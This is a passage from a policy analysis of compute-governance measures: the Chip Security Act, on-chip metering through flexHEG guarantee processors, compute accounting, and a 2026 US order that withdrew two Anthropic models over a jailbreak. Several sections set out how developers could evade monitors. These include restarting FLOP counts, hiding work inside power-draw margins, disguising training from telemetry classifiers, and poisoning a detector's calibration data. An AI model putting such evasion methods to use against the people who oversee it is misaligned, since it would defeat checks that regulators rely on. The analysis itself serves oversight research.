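Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account more believable. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim of fighting "possible smuggling and diversion". Three days later, its chief executive told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia is therefore already imposing a kind of check on some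 customers, but it chose the tool and which customers must use it, and it left out American buyers.

Supporters include shipment-tracking companies, which would gain business, and FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group that expects the bill to make existing export controls more effective. The original US House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) also offered exporters the prospect of more flexible controls in return, because better detection of smuggling would allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries.

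### The Clipper comparison

The critics' most serious objection is about security. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the safety of its chips, Nvidia said the chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would be a mistake. It compared such features to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government proposed in 1993.

Every Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to a suspect's calls. Critics objected that a store of everyone's keys would attract thieves and invite abuse. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could also evade the surveillance. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed, but only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A user could try random blocks until one passed,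 after about 65,536 (2^16) attempts on average, and then make strongly encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt. The government eventually abandoned the chip.

The sponsors reply in the bill's June text, which states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), a physical change to the hardware, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Timing a chip's reply also does not require anyone to hold a key to the customer's data. A company that relied on audits or signed statements would not have to change its chips.

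Most of the comparison therefore does not hold. A stolen master key is a much greater danger with off-switches and remote licences than with a location check. Blaze's discovery is more relevant, because it showed that users can defeat a hurried design, and smugglers would certainly try. But a smuggler who defeats a location check leaves the government no worse off than it is now.

Any new software that answers outside servers gives attackers something else to probe, so some risk remains. The bill has the Secretary examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities, but its clearest instruction to do so is for the later study, after the first mechanisms are in use. If Nvidia shipped the same software to everyone, American developers would share this risk even though nobody would be checking their chips. This is the only downside of the bill that could affect a training cluster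 in the United States.

### Where the frontier developers stand

Anthropic is the only frontier developer reported to support the bill. Amodei reportedly backed it in his second essay on pacing the frontier. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have no known public position on the bill. Some of them may agree with the trade associations and prefer to let them make the case, but their silence is not evidence of that.

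The bill would place little burden on any of these companies in the United States. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have the most to do because they run cloud data centres around the world. Google and Amazon might also have duties as chip designers when they send their own chips abroad. Meta, OpenAI and xAI would have to account for any covered chips they operated in other countries. Anthropic rents much of its capacity, so the companies it rents from would probably handle most of the work.

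The inequality used earlier for audited disclosures implies that a developer that trains in the United States should favour the bill, even if none of its American rivals are metered. Leakage, loss of control and overhead are all close to zero for such a developer, while fewer smuggled chips would mean weaker Chinese competitors. If these incentives were enough to bring developers out in support, more of them would probably have spoken up by now.

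Developers were more open about their views on the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, and would have made exports easier for trusted American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed it. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill, and asked why Huang now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

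The GAIN AI Act offered its supporters earlier access to scarce chips, and Amazon and Microsoft also stood to gain from easier exports to their foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act gives them no such advantage, and neither company is known to have endorsed it. This suggests that developers are more likely to support a bill because it benefits them directly than because its burden falls on someone else. But this comparison covers only two bills, and companies have other reasons to keep quiet. All of them except perhaps Google depend heavily on Nvidia for chips and may not want to offend it again.

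Anthropic is therefore the only developer that appears to back hardware checks on others, and self-interest may not be its main reason. Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on keeping American companies ahead of China, so he would have reason to support the bill even if Anthropic gained nothing commercially. Anthropic has also accepted outside scrutiny of itself by promising to admit embedded evaluators.

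Anthropic's support for the bill is very weak evidence about whether it would accept metering of its own clusters. The bill would not measure computing, would not reach American clusters, and would leave Anthropic's training plans as private as they are now. A better test would be a proposal to extend the same inventories to data centres in the United States. Developers already know where their chips are, so they could hardly call this technically infeasible, and any objection would have to be about who else should have that information.

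## Metering built into the chip

The checks in the Chip Security Act would show, at most, where a chip is. Researchers have proposed chips that could also prove what they had computed, without revealing the developer's code, data or model weights. They call this flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. David Dalrymple originated the idea, and *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) described an early version. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) worked it out in more detail in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

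On-chip metering aims for privacy-preserving verification, in which an outsider confirms that a company followed a rule and learns as little else as possible. Many of a developer's reasons for refusing a meter concern what the readings would reveal, so a meter that revealed almost nothing should be easier to accept.

In a flexHEG, the AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a much smaller "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which holds a secret key for signing statements about them. If the device is set up only for verification, the processor keeps records and signs statements, and the developer decides whether to hand them over. The device can also be set up to enforce rules by blocking any work that would break them.

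### From one chip's log to a signed total

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how these processors could count the FLOP used to produce a model. Before a run, every chip powers down to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero. The counter rises as the chip computes. When the chip sends results to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a record, called a receipt, of the FLOP that went into them.

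Each processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and changes an entry only when a higher figure arrives. Adding each new figure to the processor's own total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when the two chips had performed only 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data that chips in a cluster exchange.

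At the end of the run, the processors combine their receipts and sign a statement, for example that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A regulator can check the signature without learning the exact total, the number of chips or anything about the method.

A dishonest developer could try to restart the count by stopping a run, moving the half-trained model out of the cluster, and bringing it back disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could vouch for incoming data, or that the system could delay large amounts of it. If each run had a limit of 10^26 FLOP and each restart meant a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about 30 months. Either rule would also inconvenience an honest developer that wanted to train on last week's data.

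The count may also miss work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem, if the developer throws them away. Reinforcement learning can produce many of these, so the undercount could be large.

### Snapshots and repeated work

A signed total is reliable only if the records behind it are. So that an auditor can check these records, the guarantee processor can take snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and compute a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the snapshot changes. The processor stores the hashes, and the developer keeps the snapshots. In an audit, the developer has to produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that lead from one to the next. The auditor then re-runs part of the work to see whether it produces the next snapshot.

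If an auditor re-ran part of the training on an ordinary computer, the developer would have to hand over its model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that instead does this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. During training, the system records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of the model's layers. The auditor later picks a block and a stretch of training, and the system repeats only that part inside the protected area. The auditor needs to learn only whether the results matched.

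The guarantee processor could also check calculations as they happen. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could test about one operation in 192. If it chose which operations to test at random, a developer that faked 1,000 operations would have a (191/192)^1,000 chance of going undetected, or about 0.5 percent.

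AI chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when a computation is re-run, so a checker has to allow some difference, and a developer might hide cheating within that margin. One of the open problems Baker and colleagues list is how to detect code and data designed to fool partial re-running. Mathematical proofs of correct training would make re-running unnecessary, but *OVIG* (2026), which proposes its own replay method, describes current proof systems as resource-intensive and hard to use at scale.

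### One month's accounts for a cluster

Receipts cover the work a developer reports. The developer also needs compute accounting to show that it did no other work, which involves checking for unexplained chip-hours.

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s over a 30-day month. It has 100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours available. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, its maximum output is

100,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

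Suppose the receipts add up as follows. The figures are invented and based on efficiencies of 35 percent for pre-training, 20 percent for experiments and reinforcement learning, and 10 percent for serving customers.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of time | FLOP performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | 36.0 | 50% | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Experiments and reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 25% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
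| Serving customers | 12.6 | 17.5% | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Idle or under repair | 3.6 | 5% | 0 |
| Unexplained | 1.8 | 2.5% | Unknown |

The unexplained 1.8 million chip-hours equal 2,500 chips running all month. At 35 percent efficiency, they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well short of the European threshold of 10^25. But a hidden run could continue into the next month, so the checker has to add each month's unexplained chip-hours to the earlier ones. If the same gap appeared every month, the total would be enough to pass the European threshold in the fifth month and 10^26 FLOP in a little under four years.

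Counting only FLOP would leave much more of the cluster's capacity unaccounted for. The declared jobs performed about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A checker who saw only the totals could not tell this waiting from hidden work. The guarantee processor could help, since it monitors the data going in and out of the chip while the declared job is running.

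A power meter outside the chip leaves much more room for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing an operator could hide by running its declared work in the most energy-saving way. On Nvidia A100 chips, one such schedule hid at least 41 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when they assumed that the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. If those fractions held for the cluster above, power readings alone could miss 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, and 1.5 × 10^25 could still go undetected with the re-runs and other restrictions.

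The guarantee processors could check the table and sign a statement that no run had exceeded the limit and that less than 3 percent of chip-hours were unexplained. The regulator would then not have to see the table, but it would still need its own count of the chips.

The processors also could not reliably fill in the categories that Dean and Larsen want disclosed. Petrie and Aarne hope that a guarantee processor could recognise reinforcement learning from the operations performed, but the operations would not show whether an experiment was safety work. If a rule capped capabilities research, an auditor would still have to read project descriptions, even with a perfect flexHEG.

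### How far the technology has got

Ansari surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and grades the readiness of each as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. He grades on-chip metering and flexHEG statements as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and he ranks very few mechanisms lower. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power, which is a small part of the full design.

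Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Counting from his paper in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne think a version added to existing machines could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. They favour replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster and already handles encryption in many data centres. But the largest cloud companies have their own custom network hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

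Software that guesses what a chip is doing is further along. Ansari reports that such classifiers had identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but found no systematic test against operators who tried to disguise it. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine ordinary counters on Nvidia chips once a second and tried 20 families of disguise, improving the classifier and the disguises in turn. Accuracy was 98.2 percent overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguises that the classifier had not seen.

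The operator's own software reads those counters. A cloud company can therefore mostly rely on them to monitor a tenant, but a regulator cannot rely on them to monitor a company that owns its machines.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a probe to a GPU's power supply, and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer queries, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work with no hidden training. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held for each chip, a 100,000-chip cluster would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The detector also depends on a recording that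 contains only the declared work. When Kimpson slipped 18 short stretches of training into a set of 340 used to set the alarm, the detector missed all the hidden training in one test and gave no sign of a fault.

These results matter less for a frontier developer than for a company that claims not to train models at all, because Anthropic and OpenAI are already known to train on their clusters. In the accounts above, a classifier would mainly help to check that the 12.6 million chip-hours for serving customers did not include training.

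How good a meter a government needs also depends on how far it expects a company to go to cheat. Petrie and Aarne assume that a developer under domestic regulation might cheat if it expected to get away with it, but could trust only a few employees with the secret. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of staff helped cheat emissions tests and the deception came out. A rival state could use hundreds of specialists and might plant weaknesses in the hardware.

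For a domestic regulator, Petrie and Aarne therefore think that software running in the trusted execution environments of existing processors may be enough. It would sign a record of the programs and data loaded for each job. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes a system that also monitors a machine-learning job as it runs and links its inputs to its outputs in a signed report. A developer could still run other jobs without the software, but the hours they used would appear in the unexplained remainder.

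Recording the traffic into and out of a data centre would not require changes to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Recording traffic would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but would not measure how much work is done inside.

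### Security that developers want for themselves

Developers have their own reasons to want some of this hardware, such as protecting their models from theft. A model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would have something that cost an enormous amount to train. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six new security measures, including trusted computing for AI chips. Each chip would prove its identity cryptographically, and the model's weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

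The general name for this is confidential computing. It keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it, and relies on attestation. Companies first used it on ordinary processors. GPUs have supported it only since 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a design for answering customers' queries this way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* considers both AI chips with built-in protection and chips that must rely on a protected ordinary processor beside them. Irregular says the purposes are to secure model weights and keep users' data private.

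*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all have such systems in use, and puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027 at about 70 percent. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's cloud has a service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system instructions it has approved, so that a customer can check them. The developer Cohere sells a product that protects both the ordinary processor and the GPU, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* names a separate Intel service that attests to the product. NVIDIA has published a design that would let a developer install its model on a customer's machines and keep sole control of the weights.

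All of these systems run finished models. Training a frontier model would require extending the protection across thousands of servers. Petrie and Aarne reported that in April 2025 Nvidia's version worked only within a single server, though the company had suggested wider support would follow. A year later, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still judged trusted execution ready for smaller models but not for frontier ones.

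Attestation protects the developer from other people by letting the developer or its customer use keys and signatures to check a machine before trusting it. Under metering, an outsider would use much the same keys and signatures to check the developer. A company can therefore want attestation very much and still refuse to let a regulator use it.

OpenAI's plans for its own hardware show the same difference. Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, discussed what its future systems would need in a talk at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* lists his safety measures, which include kill switches in AI clusters, telemetry that detects abnormal behaviour, and secure paths through the chips. Ho wanted these in case OpenAI's own models misbehaved, but a critic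 of flexHEGs might object to every one of them if a government controlled it. In its security paper for partner countries, OpenAI likewise promises close monitoring and auditing, but says nobody will get the access the paper describes without the company's direct approval.

Petrie and colleagues still expect the demand for security to help flexHEGs. They sketch a path in which companies first buy protected hardware to prevent theft, governments then require it for sensitive data centres, and much later states use it to check compliance with an international agreement. The early steps are plausible because developers would pay for them voluntarily, and they would weaken the argument that attestation is impractical. But metering also requires someone to add counters and give an outsider the right to query them, and a developer gets no extra protection from theft by agreeing to either.

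### A part that could fail or spy

A guarantee processor would be one more component in machines that already break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Engineers need to reach broken parts quickly, but a sealed enclosure is designed to keep people out.

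Some versions could destroy expensive hardware by mistake. To stop an intruder from bypassing the rules, the enclosure could respond to tampering by sending a damaging voltage through the chip or, in the most experimental proposal, by igniting a small charge on its surface. A developer can reasonably refuse to install such enclosures throughout a data center. But Petrie and Aarne think verification needs only an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, so the risk to hardware is an objection to enforcement more than to metering.

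The guarantee processor would have access to everything that entered and left the chip, so it would be very useful for spying. Its designers propose publishing its plans and checking randomly chosen samples against them. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result only when two of them produce it. These precautions should make a hidden backdoor much harder to plant, though they can't rule out an accidental flaw in the shared design. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that the company's protected system is also exposed to attackers who can physically probe the hardware or measure its power use.

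### Lost speed

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting a chip's traffic would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power for the connection to the wider network, 3 percent for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and 11 percent for all traffic to the chip's own memory. Special circuits could reduce these figures. Encryption is only part of the overhead, however, and Ansari found no published study of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor.

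Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers might tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in the cost of a data centre in normal conditions, 5 percent if a regulation required it, and 20 percent if the company's leaders strongly supported the system. At Anthropic's rate of spending, 5 percent would be about $2 billion a year and 20 percent about $8 billion. If the company was going to encrypt its traffic for security anyway, it would have to justify only the cost that metering added beyond encryption.

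### What yes-or-no answers reveal

Statements that reveal only whether a run was below a limit can still reveal its approximate size if there are enough of them. For example, a rival who knows that a run used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP could learn the total to within about 7 percent from five such statements, if each one halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Fixing the limits in advance or allowing only a few statements per run would prevent this.

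Before a run, flexHEG chips have to exchange encryption keys so that they can work together. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor first asks an outside authority to approve the list of chips it will send data to. The authority would learn from these requests when a run began and how many chips it used. In the other version, the processors look up the keys in a table stored locally, and nobody outside learns anything. A developer negotiating over a flexHEG should care a lot about which version it gets.

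### Rules that can change later

FlexHEGs have to accept updates because AI methods change and security flaws need repair. The designers suggest that an update should take effect only if a set number of approved parties sign it, perhaps three out of five. If a developer held one of the five keys, the others could outvote it. If every party had to agree, the developer could veto an update, but any other party could also block an urgent repair. An update could also change who votes on later updates.

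Dalrymple originally wanted rules that would limit their own future versions, so that no later update could, for example, make the chips report to a government. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Someone would have to define a term such as "backdoor" with mathematical precision, then enforce the definition with a layer of software that nobody could ever correct. They add that whoever set the rules might not agree to limit their own power.

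They think the best way to protect users is to drop forced updates and use the devices mainly for verification. A developer could then ignore an update, and its signed statements would show which version of the rules they referred to. A government could still pass a law demanding more detailed statements, but the developer could challenge the law before anything changed on its cluster. A device that enforces rules offers less protection, because whoever issues its licence can withhold it.

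The invented figures used earlier for audited disclosures show how much this choice could matter. There, a developer accepted metering once it covered 60 percent of its rivals' computing. Suppose a flexHEG cuts the cost of leaked secrets from 500 to 100, and the developer's own security spending covers half of the overhead, reducing it from 400 to 200. The threshold becomes

q* = (100 + 300 + 200 − 300) / 1,500 = 0.2

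The developer would then accept metering if one of its four rivals were metered. Suppose the device also enforces rules that other parties can change, and this raises the cost of lost control from 300 to 900. The threshold returns to 0.6, and the developer is no more willing to accept metering than it was before the engineers solved the privacy problem.

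## When the US government made a developer withdraw its models

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic could not offer its two most advanced models because the US government had ordered it to stop giving foreigners access to them. The order did not depend on a meter, and it exposed none of Anthropic's secrets to competitors. The case therefore helps separate a developer's fear of outside control from its fear of leaks.

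### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at about 90 minutes. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

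The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls only when the company refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

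The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about chip sales to China. Rozenshtein calls the Anthropic order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

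It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends Fable a question never receives the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

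A week later, the department lifted the controls, and both models returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, technical staff to help with testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane notes that the department's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

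Anthropic has not said publicly how much the 18 days cost it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors similar restrictions could recur and seriously harm its reputation. The immediate damage was limited because customers could still use Anthropic's older models and the order did not stop its clusters from running.

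### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to about 20 partners. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to delay the public launch so that the government could test the model's security. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer." OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* and said it should not become "the long-term default." The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

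OpenAI might have cooperated even if the government had not ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models, though the order probably made refusal look riskier. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration created a licensing system in practice by restricting Anthropic's models and then deciding when OpenAI could release its own. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His October article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,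 2026), notes that the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Both developers objected mainly to the lack of settled rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they disliked case-by-case decisions and were pressing the administration to codify a review process. That position was compatible with some government power over releases.

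### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the government over how the military could use its models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models.

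The courts have disagreed about the designation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. HSF Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the courts were considering parallel designations under different laws. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

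The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after supplying them was a security risk. If that concern is reasonable, developers could reasonably distrust a governed chip on much the same grounds, because a government can change the chip's rules.

The dispute also makes it hard to tell whether the government's decision in June was about safety or was an attempt to crush Anthropic, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* comments. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action."

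### How a meter could become a means of control

The government needed no special hardware to get Fable withdrawn. It learned of the jailbreak from another company and sent a letter, and Anthropic withdrew the model itself. A meter would not have revealed the jailbreak, because a count of operations does not show how a model answers questions. It would not have helped much with enforcement either, since any customer could see that Fable was no longer available. Metering therefore adds little to the government's power over models already on sale.

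The meter could have a larger effect on training. Suppose a government with the necessary legal authority ordered a developer to stop a training run at 10^26 FLOP. Customers would not notice whether the run had stopped, so without a meter officials would have to trust the developer or send inspectors. With a continuous reading, they could check within minutes. Officials may be reluctant to issue an order they cannot check, so the meter might lead them to issue orders they otherwise would not.

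A chip that needs renewed permission would go further, because officials could stop the work without the developer's cooperation. In June, Anthropic could in principle have kept Fable running and defended itself in court, though the penalties would have made that very dangerous. If the permission for its chips had lapsed, the work would have stopped before anyone heard the company's objections.

Such a stoppage would also cost more than the withdrawal of two models. Idling all of Anthropic's chips for 18 days, at about $110 million a day, would waste nearly $2 billion. This gives one way to estimate C, the cost of lost control in the earlier inequality:

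C = (p₁ − p₀) × 18 days × $110 million

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of an 18-day stoppage without the device, and p₁ is the chance with it. The calculation leaves out lost sales and the harm of falling behind competitors. The earlier example's C of $300 million corresponds to an added risk of about 15 percentage points a year. If a meter that could only report added 2 points, C would be about $40 million, and the developer would accept once the meter covered 43 percent of its rivals' computing instead of 60 percent. If a chip that needed renewed permission added 30 points, C would be about $590 million and the threshold would rise to about 80 percent. The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should care about the added risk, p₁ − p₀.

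The June order is better evidence about p₀ than about the difference. It shows that a frontier developer can already lose control of its products at short notice, whether or not it accepts a meter on its clusters.

But the order also suggests that legal promises may not stop officials from using a tool for new purposes. Ten days after Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing, his administration required a licence for two models under a rule written for military intelligence. A developer could reasonably expect officials to find new uses for a meter too, particularly during a political dispute.

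Selective enforcement could be a problem even if the readings were accurate. A hostile official could overlook unexplained chip-hours at one company and treat the same number at another as evidence of a secret training run. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, when it argued that other companies' models could do what the government objected to in Fable.

Accurate meter readings could also protect a developer from a false accusation. Anthropic defended Fable by testing it against other models, and it says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. A trusted record of a cluster's work could help in the same way if officials suspected a hidden training run. It would help much less if officials acted before examining the evidence, as they did in June.

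Anthropic's policy has already moved from disclosure towards control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published days before the June order, Amodei, the company's chief executive, explains that Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 partly so that governments could learn enough to design binding rules. He now wants those rules, and says stricter ones may be needed relatively soon. A developer that accepts a meter should expect someone, possibly another developer, to propose limits based on the readings.

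### Limits a developer might accept

Amodei's essay contains the most detailed statement by a developer about the government powers it would accept. Models above a compute threshold would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

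The essay does not mention metering, so applying its limits to a meter takes some interpretation. To decide which models need testing, a government would need only the total compute used to train each one, or just a signed statement that the total was above or below the threshold. It would not need live readings or a breakdown of the company's research.

A meter reading could also have narrow consequences. Tech Policy Press argues that compute is useful for screening models but does not define their risk, partly because further training that uses little compute can still change what a model can do. Crossing the compute threshold should therefore trigger a test, and only the test's result should justify blocking the model.

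Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing. With metering, an independent auditor could hold the detailed record and tell the government only about a breach, which would make it harder for officials to search the readings for a pretext. The auditor would need protection from the developer as well as from the government, since an auditor who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to report a breach.

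Delaying outsiders' access to the readings would offer further protection. Dean and Larsen propose audited disclosures about every two weeks, which would be often enough to show whether a company was slowing down but too seldom for anyone to direct its work from hour to hour. A developer could accept these reports and still refuse a live feed.

Appeal is harder to arrange because courts are slow. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in February and was still unresolved in November. A frontier training run that started in February would probably have finished by then, so winning an appeal would do a developer little good if its chips had been idle throughout. But waiting for a court could be dangerous if a model really could help someone attack a power grid. Conner suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. A similar power could apply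 to training, with orders that expire after a few days unless a court renews them.

Amodei also thinks anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which would make an appeal fairer. The June order did roughly the opposite by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they might have needed to examine the alleged flaw. Under a metering rule, the equivalent would be giving the developer a right to see every reading that officials use against it.

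The remaining limit is that the meter should have no shutdown function. Amodei's June proposal would work without one, because a developer can withdraw a released model itself. The rules he proposed in November also cover models that a company uses only internally, where outsiders cannot easily see whether it has obeyed. That difficulty is a good reason to have a meter, but it does little to justify an off switch, because the government can already punish an American developer that defies an order. In June, a letter was enough to make Anthropic comply the same day.

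## Which chips developers buy, rent and design

A meter built into a chip measures a frontier training run only if the developer trains on that chip. A developer that dislikes one company's metered chips may be able to train on another's, and several leading developers already use two or more kinds of chip.

### What each developer trains on

Analysts compare fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic against that of an Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, which include computing power used for research and for serving customers.

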